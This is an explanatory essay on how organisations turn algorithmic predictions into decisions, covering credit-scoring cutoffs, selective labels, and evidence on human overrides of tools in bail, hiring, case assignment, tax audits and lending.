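# Managing algorithms in organisations: how oversight, incentives and process design determine whether predictive tools improve decisions

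## How a prediction becomes a decision in an organisation

A predictive tool is software that estimates an unknown outcome, such as loan default or next week's sales, from past data. Firms and public agencies use such tools when they decide whom to hire, what to stock, which premises to inspect and whom to lend to. Usually the tool advises and an employee decides. A more accurate tool often fails to improve decisions, and many of the reasons are organisational: the goals managers set, the freedom they give staff, what they reward, and whether anybody checks the results. The subject draws on economics, psychology, operations research and information systems. The journal *Management Science* received a record 319 submissions for an issue on it, and the editors chose 39, according to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*.

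Consumer lending is a good example of how a prediction becomes a decision. Lenders have scored applicants for decades, and the gains and losses are measured in money, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

### One loan application, from form to feedback

When someone applies for credit, the bank combines the application form with its own records and a report from a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment histories from many lenders. People have already shaped this information, because somebody chose the questions on the form and other lenders chose what to report. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), a chapter of the US bank regulator's manual for its examiners, describes how some banks did not report their customers' credit limits. A scoring formula might then substitute a customer's highest past balance for the missing limit, making her seem closer to her limit than she was and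 lowering her score.

The tool turns these data into a score, its numerical estimate for one case. In the simplest systems, the score is a sum of points for things like income, years in the job and whether the applicant rents or owns. Other systems produce a probability of default directly. Either way, developers must first decide what counts as "default". FICO scores, the best-known American credit scores, rank people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on a debt within 24 months. A bank wants to know whether this loan will make money over its life, which is slightly different. A proxy target is a measurable outcome that a model predicts in place of the one the organisation cares about, and the gap between the two can be small or large enough to cause serious damage.

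Next, the software compares the score with a threshold, or cutoff, that managers have set, and produces a recommendation to lend or refuse. Some banks use two scores with a cutoff for each, which leaves a grey area of applicants who pass one and fail the other. The FDIC manual tells managers to track past losses for each combination of scores in that area and adjust the cutoffs accordingly.

A loan officer then sees the recommendation and decides whether to follow it. If the bank lends, it finds out over months or years whether the borrower repays. Finally, somebody compares those outcomes with the scores and repairs the model if it has drifted. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which covers conventional statistical models but not generative AI, calls this comparison "outcomes analysis". It also asks for "effective challenge", which means critical review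 of a model by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get it changed. Standing is the easiest of these to overlook, but without it an analyst who finds a fault may be unable to get it fixed.

### Where the cutoff comes from

Suppose a loan that the borrower repays earns the bank G, and a loan that goes bad loses it L. Let p be the chance of default. Refusing the applicant earns nothing. Lending earns G with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, so its expected value is

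(1 − p) × G − p × L.

The bank should lend when this is above zero, that is, when G is greater than p × (G + L). Dividing through gives the rule:

lend if p < G / (G + L).

If a bank gains G = 100 from a repaid loan and loses L = 900 on a default, the cutoff is 100/1,000, or a 10% chance of default. An applicant with a 5% chance of default is worth 95 − 45 = 50 to the bank on average. At 10% the bank breaks even. At 15% it expects to lose 50, so it rejects an applicant who has an 85% chance of repaying. The rejection follows from the size of L, though it can look harsh or even irrational to the applicant. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general version of this rule and makes the same point about card payments, where a bank can be right to block a large transaction that is probably legitimate.

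The derivation assigns refusal a cost of zero whether or not the applicant would have repaid, because no money moves in either case. Elkan found an error on this point in a widely used set of German credit data, whose cost table assigns 5 to lending to a bad customer, 1 to refusing a good one and 0 to refusing a bad one. The error doesn't change the cutoff, which is correctly one in six, but it makes comparisons of total costs wrong. For example, one bank might lend to one good and one bad customer and refuse one of each, while another lends to four customers who all repay. If a repaid loan earns 1 and a bad loan loses 5, the banks' results differ by 8, but the table gives a difference of 6.

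Elkan advises estimating the probability first, then working out the decision from the costs. Software does not do this unless someone sets it up to. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a page in the documentation for the popular programming library scikit-learn, warns that the library's default cutoff of 50% is most likely wrong for the task at hand. A lender that left the default in place would be acting as if a bad loan cost no more than a good one earned. In the example above, it would accept applicants with a 40% chance of default and lose an average of 300 on each.

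The rule also separates the score from the cutoff, which people often confuse. The score is a prediction that repayment records can show to be wrong, while the cutoff depends on G and L, which reflect what the organisation wants. Two lenders can therefore use the same tool, agree on an applicant's score and make different decisions. For example, a credit union that exists to serve people with little credit history might count a further 125 of benefit for each borrower who repays. Its G would then be 225 and its cutoff 225/1,125, or 20%, so it would lend to the applicant at 15% whom the commercial bank refused.

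Courts face the same kind of choice when they decide whom to jail before trial. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) describes a simulation on New York City data in which an algorithm ranked defendants by risk better than judges did. However accurate the ranking, the city would still have to choose how to use it. It could reduce crime and missed court dates while jailing as many people as before, or it could detain up to 40% fewer people with no increase in crime or missed court dates.

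The choice of proxy target and data reflects value judgements, so the score is neutral only once those choices are fixed. The cutoff rule also needs a real probability, so a points total that only ranks applicants has to be converted into default rates first. Those rates need to be accurate, because if people scored at 10% default at 15%, even a perfectly chosen cutoff will lose money.

### Advice, and the freedom to ignore it

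An organisation that automates a decision lets the tool's recommendation take effect without human approval. One that uses the tool for advice gives somebody discretion, which is the authority to override the recommendation by deciding differently. Adherence is the share of recommendations that people follow. Under automation, adherence is always complete, so the quality of decisions depends only on the score and the cutoff. With advice, it also depends on which recommendations people reject. A bank with an excellent model can therefore still make poor lending decisions if its staff override the wrong recommendations.

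Lenders distinguish overrides by direction. The Open Risk Manual, an online risk management reference, defines a high-side override as rejecting a case the system would accept, and a low-side override as accepting a case the system would reject.

The best reason to override a tool is private information, meaning relevant facts that the person knows and the tool lacks. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) mentions applicants with a County Court Judgment, a British court record of an unpaid debt. If the scoring model does not include such judgments, staff may reject these applicants by hand despite a good score. But private information justifies an override only if it moves the estimated risk across the cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is a 10% risk of default, and a loan officer learns that the applicant's employer is about to close a plant. The officer should refuse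 the loan if this raises the risk from 8% to 15%, but should still lend if it raises the risk from 3% to 6%.

People also override for worse reasons. Algorithm aversion, which psychologists have studied in many experiments, is the habit of giving an algorithm's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. Automation bias is the opposite habit of accepting a machine's output without adequate checking, including when it is wrong. The causes of overrides are hard to tell apart because an override made from knowledge looks the same in the records as one made from irritation. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Overrides and Second Review Process* adds that overrides can widen access to credit but can also lead to unlawful discrimination. It also says that frequent overrides suggest the scoring system does not match the lender's own policy. On that reading, a high override rate is a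 reason to examine the tool or the cutoff before examining the staff.

### The outcomes a lender never sees

Banks don't observe whether the applicants they reject would have repaid. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) reanalyses the files of a German bank that received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000. Of those borrowers, 169 (about 4%) defaulted. The bank has no outcomes for the other 5,780 applicants, so it cannot tell whether its scoring model was right about them or count how many good customers it turned away.

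Organisations face the problem of selective labels when earlier decisions determine which cases' outcomes they can see. In machine learning, a "label" is a known outcome. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, for example, nobody learns whether he would have skipped court. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) traces the term to a 2017 paper on bail by Lakkaraju and colleagues. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists the same problem in medical testing, child welfare, hiring and financial auditing.

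Lenders can rarely measure how much their accepted customers differ from everyone who applies, because doing so means lending to people they expect to default. Monedo, an online lender making small loans in Spain, did so by approving 1,967 applicants at random. Kozodoi and colleagues report that 66% of them fell at least three months behind, against 39% of the customers Monedo had accepted in the normal way. Most lenders have far safer customers, so these rates will not carry over to other banks, but the gap shows that accepted customers can be a poor guide to applicants as a whole.

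A lender that tests its model only on customers it accepted will therefore overestimate how well the model works. In a simulation by the same researchers, a lender repeatedly retrained its model on its own accepted customers. When tested on those customers, the model appeared to let through about 1.4% bad loans, compared with about 21% when tested on a sample of all applicants.

The missing outcomes of rejected applicants are harder to estimate when staff use information that the data don't record. Suppose 100 applicants look identical to the tool. Loan officers interview them, turn away the 50 who seem shaky, and lend to the rest, of whom 3 default. A model trained on these records will put the risk for the whole group at 6%, below the cutoff of 10%. But if 10 of the rejected 50 would also have defaulted, the true risk is 13%. If the bank relies on the 6% estimate to drop the interviews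 and lend to everyone, it expects to gain 4,000 but loses 3,000, because the estimate was based only on applicants the officers had approved. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses this case formally. When the decision maker saw more than the data contain, the records alone generally give only a range for how well an algorithm would have performed.

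Statistical corrections also have limits. Bücker tried to estimate how strongly the German bank's decisions tracked true creditworthiness among applicants with similar recorded characteristics. The best estimate was that a good risk had about 939 times the odds of acceptance of a bad one. But the plausible range ran from 1.6 times to roughly 630,000 times, so the bank could have been barely selective or close to infallible. The method needed a characteristic that predicts repayment but played no part in the bank's decision, and none of the 13 characteristics on file met both conditions. This is to be expected, because a bank that is trying to predict repayment will use whatever predicts it.

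Selective labels also distort how an organisation judges its staff. If a loan officer approves an applicant the tool would have refused (a low-side override), the organisation sees how the loan performs, and a bad result can embarrass the officer. Refusing an applicant the tool would have accepted (a high-side override) creates no loan and therefore no repayment record, so an officer could make this mistake for an entire career without it showing in the data.

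### From Meehl's box score to the management question

The argument over whether people or formulas predict better is much older than machine learning. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men paroled in Illinois. To predict who would succeed on parole, he took 21 facts about each man and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists made the same prediction by impression. They did slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure, and they left a sizeable share of cases undecided.

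In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about 20 studies comparing "clinical" predictions, made by a person weighing the evidence in their head, with "statistical" predictions, made by a formula. The formula did as well or better in essentially every study. Four decades later, Grove and Meehl (1996) reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the two were roughly tied in another 64, and people were more accurate in 8, which had nothing obvious in common. In most of the studies, the people had all the formula's information and more.

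Grove and Meehl rejected the argument that sensible professionals use both equations and their own judgement. When an equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the dean's committee predicts the opposite, the school has to go with one of them. Every override policy is a way of deciding which prediction to follow.

Dawes (1979) argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that even a crude formula can predict better than people, because people know what to look for but are bad at combining the information. At the University of Oregon, he compared professors' later ratings of psychology graduate students with predictions that could have been made at admission. The admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with the later ones (a correlation of 1 would be perfect prediction). A formula that gave equal weight to test score, college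 grades and the selectivity of the college correlated 0.48.

Dawes's comparison is weaker than it looks. He had usable committee ratings for only 23 of the 111 students. The committee had also admitted all of them, so this is a case of selective labels. It probably makes the committee look worse than it was, because the applicants it had rated lowest were missing. The one apparent exception Dawes discusses comes from lending. Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to pick out which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and on average they got 74% right, against 72% for simple models built to imitate their own judgements. When another researcher rescaled the financial ratios, most of the models beat the officers they imitated, though again by a small margin.

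None of these studies tested what happens when a working organisation gives the formula to its employees. That became a practical question in the 2010s, as data and computing got cheap and managers read about it in pieces such as the 2016 *Harvard Business Review* article "Algorithms Need Managers, Too". Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2019), in *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?*, note that there was much more research on the statistical gains from algorithms than on their use in practice. Early in 2016 they gave Boston's restaurant inspectors lists that mixed the inspectors' own priorities with the picks of two algorithms. One was a machine-learning model that used online reviews, and the other averaged each restaurant's past violations. The two did about equally well, and both found roughly 50% more violations, weighted by severity, than the inspectors' picks. But the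 inspectors visited 61% of the top restaurants from their own rankings and only about 31% of those from the algorithms'. They may have had good reasons, since finding violations was not their only aim. Still, the city would have gained more from raising compliance with the simple average than from replacing it with the machine-learning model.

Researchers and practitioners draw different lessons from this history, and four views of what managers should do run through the debate:

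- Managers should limit overrides, because people usually combine evidence worse than a formula does and so tend to make its recommendations worse when they change them.
- Managers should leave staff discretion, because staff have private information and can notice when a case is unlike anything in the tool's data.
- Managers should redesign goals, data and work around the model, because an accurate prediction of the wrong target, or one that arrives where nobody can act on it, improves nothing.
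- Managers should not count on human oversight as a safeguard until they have shown that it catches errors, because reviewers often approve bad recommendations and overrule good ones.

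## The case for limiting human overrides

Supporters of strict limits on overrides can accept that staff know things the tool doesn't. They argue that overrides add error as well as knowledge, and that the error is usually larger. If they are right, an organisation can make better decisions by limiting overrides, even though it loses some useful information.

### How knowledge can make a decision worse

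"Noise" is unwanted variation between judgements of similar cases. Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan describe two forms of it in criminal courts. Different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and a single judge treats similar cases differently from day to day. A formula's scores can be wrong, but it gives identical cases the same score regardless of the time of day or the previous case.

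A person with more information than a tool can still make worse predictions if her judgment is inconsistent. Suppose the bank that lends when the risk of default is under 10% has a tool that lacks information only an interview reveals, so that applicants' true risks typically lie 3 percentage points above or below their scores (a standard deviation of 3). A loan officer has all the tool's information and learns the missing fact from interviews. But her mood and the previous applicant also affect her judgment, so her estimates typically miss the true risk by 5 points. Her average squared error, a common measure of prediction accuracy, is 25, compared with 9 for the tool.

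The bank shouldn't throw her opinion away, but it should discount it. If the two kinds of error are independent and follow bell curves, the part of any disagreement that reflects real knowledge is, on average,

3² / (3² + 5²) = 9/34, or about 26%.

Suppose the tool puts an applicant's risk at 7% and she puts it at 13%. The best estimate is 7 + 0.26 × 6, or about 8.6%, so the bank should still lend. If the tool's figure is 9% and hers is 15%, the best estimate is about 10.6%, and she is right to refuse. Overrides can therefore help when the score is already near the cutoff or the private information is unusually reliable. But few people would discount their own disagreement with a machine by three-quarters. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) cites psychological research showing that interviewers are often overconfident about how well they read candidates.

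In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, the study behind the New York bail simulation described earlier, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) found signs that noise made judges' decisions worse. They trained one model to predict what judges would decide, rather than what defendants would do. Such a model copies the judges' general habits but drops their inconsistency, along with most of what they learned outside the recorded data. Decisions based on its predictions still did better at reducing crime than the judges' own.

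In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) put the simulated gains at up to 24.7% less crime (mostly missed court dates) or up to 41.9% fewer people in jail. The judges released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of risk, not just the riskiest.

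But the New York judges never saw this model, so they weren't overriding it. To learn whether overrides help, researchers need to study people who saw a recommendation and rejected it.

### Hiring against the test

Hoffman and colleagues found such people at 15 firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job. The researchers could not name the job, but it resembled data entry, grading standardised tests or call-centre work. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire about their computer skills, personality, reasoning and likely behaviour in work situations. An algorithm then rated each applicant green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged recruiters to consider the colour but let them hire whomever they liked.

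Turnover was the main problem at these firms. Half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, even though every firm gave new staff paid training, often for several weeks. The researchers therefore judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. Locations adopted the test at different dates, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. The test lengthened job tenure by about 25%, so the colours clearly contained useful information.

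The researchers measured overrides within each pool of applicants that one recruiter was considering at one location in one month. They counted an exception each time the recruiter hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a green or yellow one, then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible in that pool. Suppose five greens, three yellows and two reds apply for three jobs, and the recruiter hires two greens and a yellow. Hiring that yellow over the three remaining greens makes three exceptions. The maximum is 19, from hiring both reds and a yellow, so the exception rate is 3/19, or 16%, compared with the study's actual average of 22%.

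Recruiters who made more exceptions ended up with worse hires, which suggests that not all exceptions were based on useful knowledge. An exception rate one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points) was associated with 6% shorter tenure, after adjustments for the location, the local job market and the make-up of the applicant pool. Locations also gained less from the test if their recruiters often ignored it. More than half of the gain disappeared where the exception rate was one standard deviation above average.

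This result could be misleading in two obvious ways. First, the researchers had data on hires but not on job offers, so a recruiter who hired a yellow applicant after every green had declined would seem to have made an exception. They therefore repeated the analysis on pools with at least as many greens as jobs, where this is less likely, and the result held. Second, the greens in some pools may have been weak in ways the colour didn't show. To check, the researchers looked at applicants whom a recruiter had passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though that estimate is imprecise. Compared with reds hired ahead of them, passed-over greens stayed roughly 14% longer and passed-over yellows roughly 12% longer.

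I find the second check more persuasive than the main result, because it compares individual exceptions with the people they displaced.

 

Still, the study compared recruiters by how often they overruled the test, whereas the retail experiments in the next section varied who had discretion. Recruiters who overruled the test more often did worse, but this does not show that the best number of exceptions is zero. These recruiters also rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues expect a manager's judgement to be worth more in skilled jobs with complex tasks.

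### Comparing judges with the tool at the same release rate

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) covers 37,855 cases decided by 62 bail judges who saw a tool's advice, in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool, a simple points system, gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended jail for anyone who scored 6 for new arrests. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to jail.

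Those rates don't show whether the judges were right. A judge may release someone against the tool's advice because she thinks he is less risky than his score suggests, or because she is willing to accept more risk. Only the first reason is a disagreement about prediction. The researchers separate the two by comparing each judge with the tool at the same release rate.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of the 80 miss court or get arrested, a misconduct rate of 17.5%. Now take the tool's scores for the same 100 people and release the 80 with the lowest. If 12 of those would have offended, the tool's rate is 15%, and the judge's way of ranking people has cost 2.5 percentage points. If she had differed from the tool only in leniency, her 80 would have been the tool's 80 and the gap would have been zero. In symbols, the effect of judge j's discretion is

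Δ(j) = M(j) − M(s(j)),

where M(j) is the misconduct rate among the people she released, s(j) is the score cutoff that would release the same share of defendants, and M(s(j)) is the misconduct rate under that cutoff. A positive Δ means that she did worse than the tool.

Selective labels make the tool's rate hard to measure, because the judge jailed some of the people the tool would have released. The judges' rotating shifts offer a way around this problem, because they made the assignment of judges close to random among people arrested at the same time and place. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, but some released little more than 70% and others over 95%.

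The researchers use these differences as follows:

1. They take all defendants with scores below some cutoff. For each judge, they plot the share of this group that she released against the misconduct rate of those she released.
2. They draw a line through the 62 points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. Its height there estimates how often the whole group would offend if the court released everyone in it, which is what the tool would do at that cutoff. The answer was 13.8% for defendants whom the tool recommended releasing and 14.7% for all defendants.
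3. They repeat this for many cutoffs, which gives the tool's misconduct rate at every release rate in the judges' range, and subtract it from each judge's own rate.
4. They correct for luck, since a judge with few cases can look good or bad by chance, and estimate what share of judges truly did better or worse than the tool.

The result depends mostly on the random assignment. Without it, the researchers would have had to allow that all the jailed defendants might have offended if released, or that none would have, and the share of judges who did worse than the tool could have been anything from 0% to 98%. The method also relies on extending the line correctly, but the extension is often short because some judges already released nearly everyone with a low score. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining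 defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool.

In their 2023 working paper, Angelova and colleagues estimate that judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. This last estimate is the least certain, with a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all. The abstract of their article in the *Review of Economic Studies* keeps the 90% and 10% figures and describes most judges' overrides as no better than random.

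The working paper also reports that releasing every defendant would have given a lower misconduct rate (14.7%) than the judges achieved (15.9% of those released). The total amount of misconduct would still have risen, because the judges released only 83% of defendants. About 13 in every 100 defendants went on to offend under the judges' decisions, compared with nearly 15 if everyone had been released.

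To find out why most judges did so badly, the researchers divided them into a low-skill group, who very probably did worse than the tool, and a high-skill group, made up of the rest. The two groups overrode the tool about equally often and used the information it relied on in nearly the same way. The researchers then built a model of each group's habits, much as Kleinberg and colleagues had done. High-skill judges did better than the model of their group, so their private information was helping, while low-skill judges did worse than theirs. The low-skill judges put too much weight on out-of-state addresses and missing phone numbers, which predicted little, and too little on warnings from court staff that did predict misconduct.

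They also reacted to irrelevant events, which added noise to their decisions. After low-skill judges handled the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while out on bail, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while high-skill judges' rate hardly changed. Across all judges, release rates fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants. The defendants released in this period behaved no better than usual, and release rates returned to normal within a few shifts.

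### Whether the judges and recruiters wanted something else

All of this assumes that the researchers measured what the decision makers were trying to achieve. A judge might care much more about violence than about missed hearings, or think jail too harsh for someone with children at home. Some of her apparent errors would then be deliberate choices. Boston's restaurant inspectors may also have had aims that the researchers didn't measure.

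Angelova and colleagues reply that the law in this city allowed bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and that the court told them so explicitly. They also found similar results when they counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only violent arrests. When they weighted each offence by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the tool. The more accurate judges tended to have smaller racial gaps in release among defendants of equal risk, so the low-skill judges were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness. The researchers also repeated the comparison within groups defined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. If judges were deliberately lenient towards one of these groups, they should have looked competent within it, but in each group at least 74% did worse than the tool.

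These replies deal well with goals tied to recorded characteristics, but they can't rule out that judges showed a defendant mercy for reasons that appear in no file. The researchers accept that if judges had such motives, one could still say that they fell short of their legal duty, but not that they predicted badly.

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the New York data while assuming much less about what the judges wanted, and concluded that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes about risk. This doesn't contradict the 90% figure, because the 20% is a minimum, comes from a different city, and counts judges who made systematic mistakes, which is not quite the same as doing worse than a tool. Rambachan also found that replacing the judges' decisions was a clear improvement where they made systematic mistakes, but that replacing all their decisions was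 better or worse depending on the goals one assumed.

Recruiters who made more hiring exceptions did not get more productive workers in exchange for shorter tenure. Hoffman and colleagues had output per hour for 62,427 workers at six of the firms, about a quarter of all hires, and their estimates allow for at most a tiny advantage in speed. Speed and tenure cover much, though not all, of what an employer could want in a job where people work alone on a single repeated task.

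Angelova and colleagues say that the method suits only settings with a known and measurable goal, and that decision makers in sentencing and college admissions may legitimately pursue several goals at once. A high rate of overrides that look bad in those settings may mean that the tool predicts only part of what matters.

### Whether an employer could pick out the good overriders

If a tenth of judges beat the tool, the ideal policy would be to let them override it and require the others to follow it. Judges' skill seems to persist over time. Angelova and colleagues used each judge's earlier cases to predict performance in later ones and found a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for chance.

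Identifying which individuals have this skill is much harder. The average judge in the study released about 500 defendants. With a misconduct rate of 16%, chance alone typically shifts the rate for a group that size by about 1.6 percentage points. The high-skill group beat the tool by only 1.5 points on average, so a good judge's advantage is about as large as the chance variation in three years of records. The researchers say their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to rely on. An employer whose staff make a few dozen such decisions a year could not identify the skilled ones this way. The comparison is even less reliable if the most experienced people get the difficult cases, because the caseloads then aren't comparable.

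Personal traits are not much help either. Experience, sex, race, politics, a law degree and time as a prosecutor did not predict skill. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but this is a poor basis for deciding whom to trust, because the researchers tested eight traits. Even if none of the eight were related to skill, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one would pass the usual statistical test.

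Managers also can't reliably identify people who override poorly by how often they override. Among the recruiters, frequent exceptions went with worse hires, and Hoffman and colleagues suggest limiting discretion particularly for people who make them. But among the judges, the number of overrides had no clear relation to skill, so a cap on overrides would have restricted good and bad judges alike.

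However, failing to identify the best judges may make little difference. The low-skill group raised misconduct by 3.5 points compared with the tool, and the high-skill group lowered it by 1.5. For the overall increase to be 2.4 points, the low-skill group must have handled about 78% of cases. Following the tool in every case would then cut misconduct by 2.4 points. Binding only the low-skill judges to the tool would cut it by about 0.3 points more.

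Managers may also be able to keep the skilled minority's knowledge without keeping everyone's overrides. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving the tool the private information that good judges use. In a survey of 28 of the judges, those with high skill gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and financial resources, and less to race. A court could record the first three and test whether they improve the score. It could also teach the other judges what to look for and give them regular feedback on the people they released.

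The case for limiting overrides depends on the tool predicting better than staff do, which each organisation has to establish for itself. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) of the Public Safety Assessment, a prominent American bail tool. The tool's recommendations misclassified defendants more often than judges did without it, and were needlessly harsh in imposing cash bail. Forbidding judges to override it would have made their court's decisions worse. Hoffman and colleagues add that limits on discretion can demoralise managers, including those with valuable private information. Once staff stop overriding, the organisation also stops gathering records it could use to identify which of them were worth listening to.

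## The case for leaving staff and managers discretion

An organisation's records hold only part of what its staff know. A team leader knows which colleague writes well under pressure, and a buyer for a chain of shops hears from suppliers which new product is selling elsewhere. When software takes over a decision, the decision no longer draws on this knowledge. The organisation may never notice the loss, because it never recorded the missing facts.

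The bail judges and recruiters in the previous section also had information the tool lacked. Many still made worse decisions when they departed from its recommendations, although about a tenth of the judges did better than the tool. Defenders of discretion therefore need to show both that staff have such information and that decisions got worse when an organisation stopped letting staff make them, or better when it let staff intervene.

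### Who gets the hard cases

At OEFA, Peru's environmental enforcement agency, legal analysts prepare three documents for each case against a firm: the charges, a report recommending whether to impose a penalty, and a final resolution. The agency must drop any case it hasn't finished within nine months of notifying the firm of the charges, or twelve with an extension. Team leaders used to assign cases as they saw fit. In 2023 the agency faced a large backlog, so it hired dozens of temporary analysts and built software to assign the work.

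Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, report a randomised test of this software with 95 analysts and 1,405 cases. The software worked in four steps:

1. It grouped cases by industry and urgency, shuffled each group at random and dealt the cases out evenly among the analysts for that industry. It did this 100 times, which gave 100 possible allocations.
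2. In each allocation, it picked the most valuable set of cases that each analyst had time for, using standard processing times for each level of complexity.
3. It worked out a start and end date for every document.
4. It kept the allocation with the most cases due to finish by 31 December 2023.

The experiment varied both how analysts got their cases and whether the cases carried suggested completion dates. The software made lists for all 95 analysts, and 56 received theirs. The agency erased the lists for the other 39 and asked managers to share out the same cases again, so neither group drew on an easier pool. Analysts were free to ignore the suggested dates, which appeared on a random 35% of the cases that managers assigned. In the software group, 34 analysts saw dates on all their cases and 22 saw them on half.

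The software's lists made cases 5.0 percentage points less likely to be finished by 31 December, although the researchers had predicted that the software would get more cases finished on time. About 40% of cases in the sample met that date. Suggested dates raised the chance by 4.4 points. Both estimates are imprecise. The first has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 10-point reduction to zero. Without controls for the characteristics of cases and analysts, the estimated reduction falls to 4.3 points and could easily be due to chance. Fines and appeals looked much the same in both groups, though the researchers could compare them only for cases that had reached those stages.

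Ferreira and Cermeño León think the software did worse because it broke the match between hard cases and experienced analysts. Suppose an experienced analyst needs 10 days for a complex case and 5 for a simple one, while a newcomer needs 25 and 6. Together they have 4 complex cases and 8 simple ones, all due in 50 working days. If each takes 2 complex and 4 simple cases, the experienced analyst finishes in 40 days, but the newcomer needs 74 and misses the deadline on at least one case. If the experienced analyst takes all 4 complex cases and 2 simple ones, she needs 50 days, the newcomer needs 36, and they finish everything on time. Each analyst has 6 cases under both plans, so a rule that only evens out caseloads gives no reason to prefer the second.

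Managers did seem to assign work in this way. When they assigned cases, those given to experienced analysts were 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than those given to less experienced analysts. When the software assigned them, the gap was 3 points. The software cut timely completion of complex cases by about 9.5 points but made almost no difference to simple ones.

This explanation is plausible but uncertain. The difference between simple and complex cases is only borderline significant, and it shrinks in another version of the analysis. Experience alone did not predict who finished on time, and the study does not report whether experienced analysts were faster on complex cases in particular.

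The suggested dates appeared to help only when managers had assigned the cases. Among cases on the same analyst's list, dates raised timely completion by 5.3 points when managers had made the assignments and by 0.5 points when the software had, but the second estimate is so imprecise that the two effects could be equal. The dates still contrast usefully with the assignment software, because they gave analysts information without making decisions for them.

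Managers in the experiment assigned only 39 analysts rather than the whole staff, so they may have given each one more thought than usual. Ferreira and Cermeño León also caution that they did not test having software recommend an allocation that managers could override. Their result is evidence against removing the managers, but it does not show whether managers would have done even better with the software's advice.

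### Choosing which firms to audit

Tax authorities can audit only a small share of firms, so it matters which ones they choose. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) studies an experiment in Senegal in which tax inspectors selected half of the country's annual audit programme and an algorithm with a transparent risk score selected the other half. The score counted inconsistencies and anomalies in firms' tax declarations and in data from third parties, according to an earlier paper on the experiment, *How to target enforcement at scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022). The audit records run from 2018 to 2020.

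Officials were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out audits chosen by the algorithm than those chosen by inspectors. The algorithm's audits also detected 47% less evasion and cost more relative to the evasion they detected. The researchers found no reduction in corruption, although reducing it is one argument for taking such choices away from officials. An earlier abstract of the same paper, by Bachas and colleagues, put the shortfall in detected evasion at 89%. Both versions found that the algorithm's audits detected less evasion, but the estimate changed enough to warrant some caution about its size.

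The algorithm may have looked bad because inspectors knew which firms were hiding money, or because officials put less effort into the audits it had chosen. The IGC, an economic research centre, treats the experiment mainly as a failure of implementation, because so many of the algorithm's audits never happened. If inspectors do know more, the authority should let them choose the cases, but if they are reluctant to carry out the algorithm's audits, it should find out why.

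The 2022 paper suggests another possible explanation. Inspectors picked larger firms than the algorithm did, with similar rates of evasion, and the same rate yields more money at a larger firm. If firm size explains much of the gap, the inspectors' advantage came partly from information already in the tax authority's files, and a score that ranked firms by the amount at stake could have used it too.

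### Correcting a lending tool that is usually right

In Peru and Senegal, people and software made separate decisions. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) tested joint decisions, in which people saw an algorithm's recommendation and could reject it. Evaluators assessed loan applications under four conditions, with either limited or rich information about the applicant and with the algorithm's rationale either visible or hidden. In all four, the joint decisions were better than those made by either the evaluators or the algorithm alone.

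Lu told ASU News in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that following it was usually sensible. The gains came from a few cases in which evaluators caught its mistakes. Evaluators rejected fewer good borrowers without approving many more bad ones. Too much disagreement with the algorithm made decisions worse.

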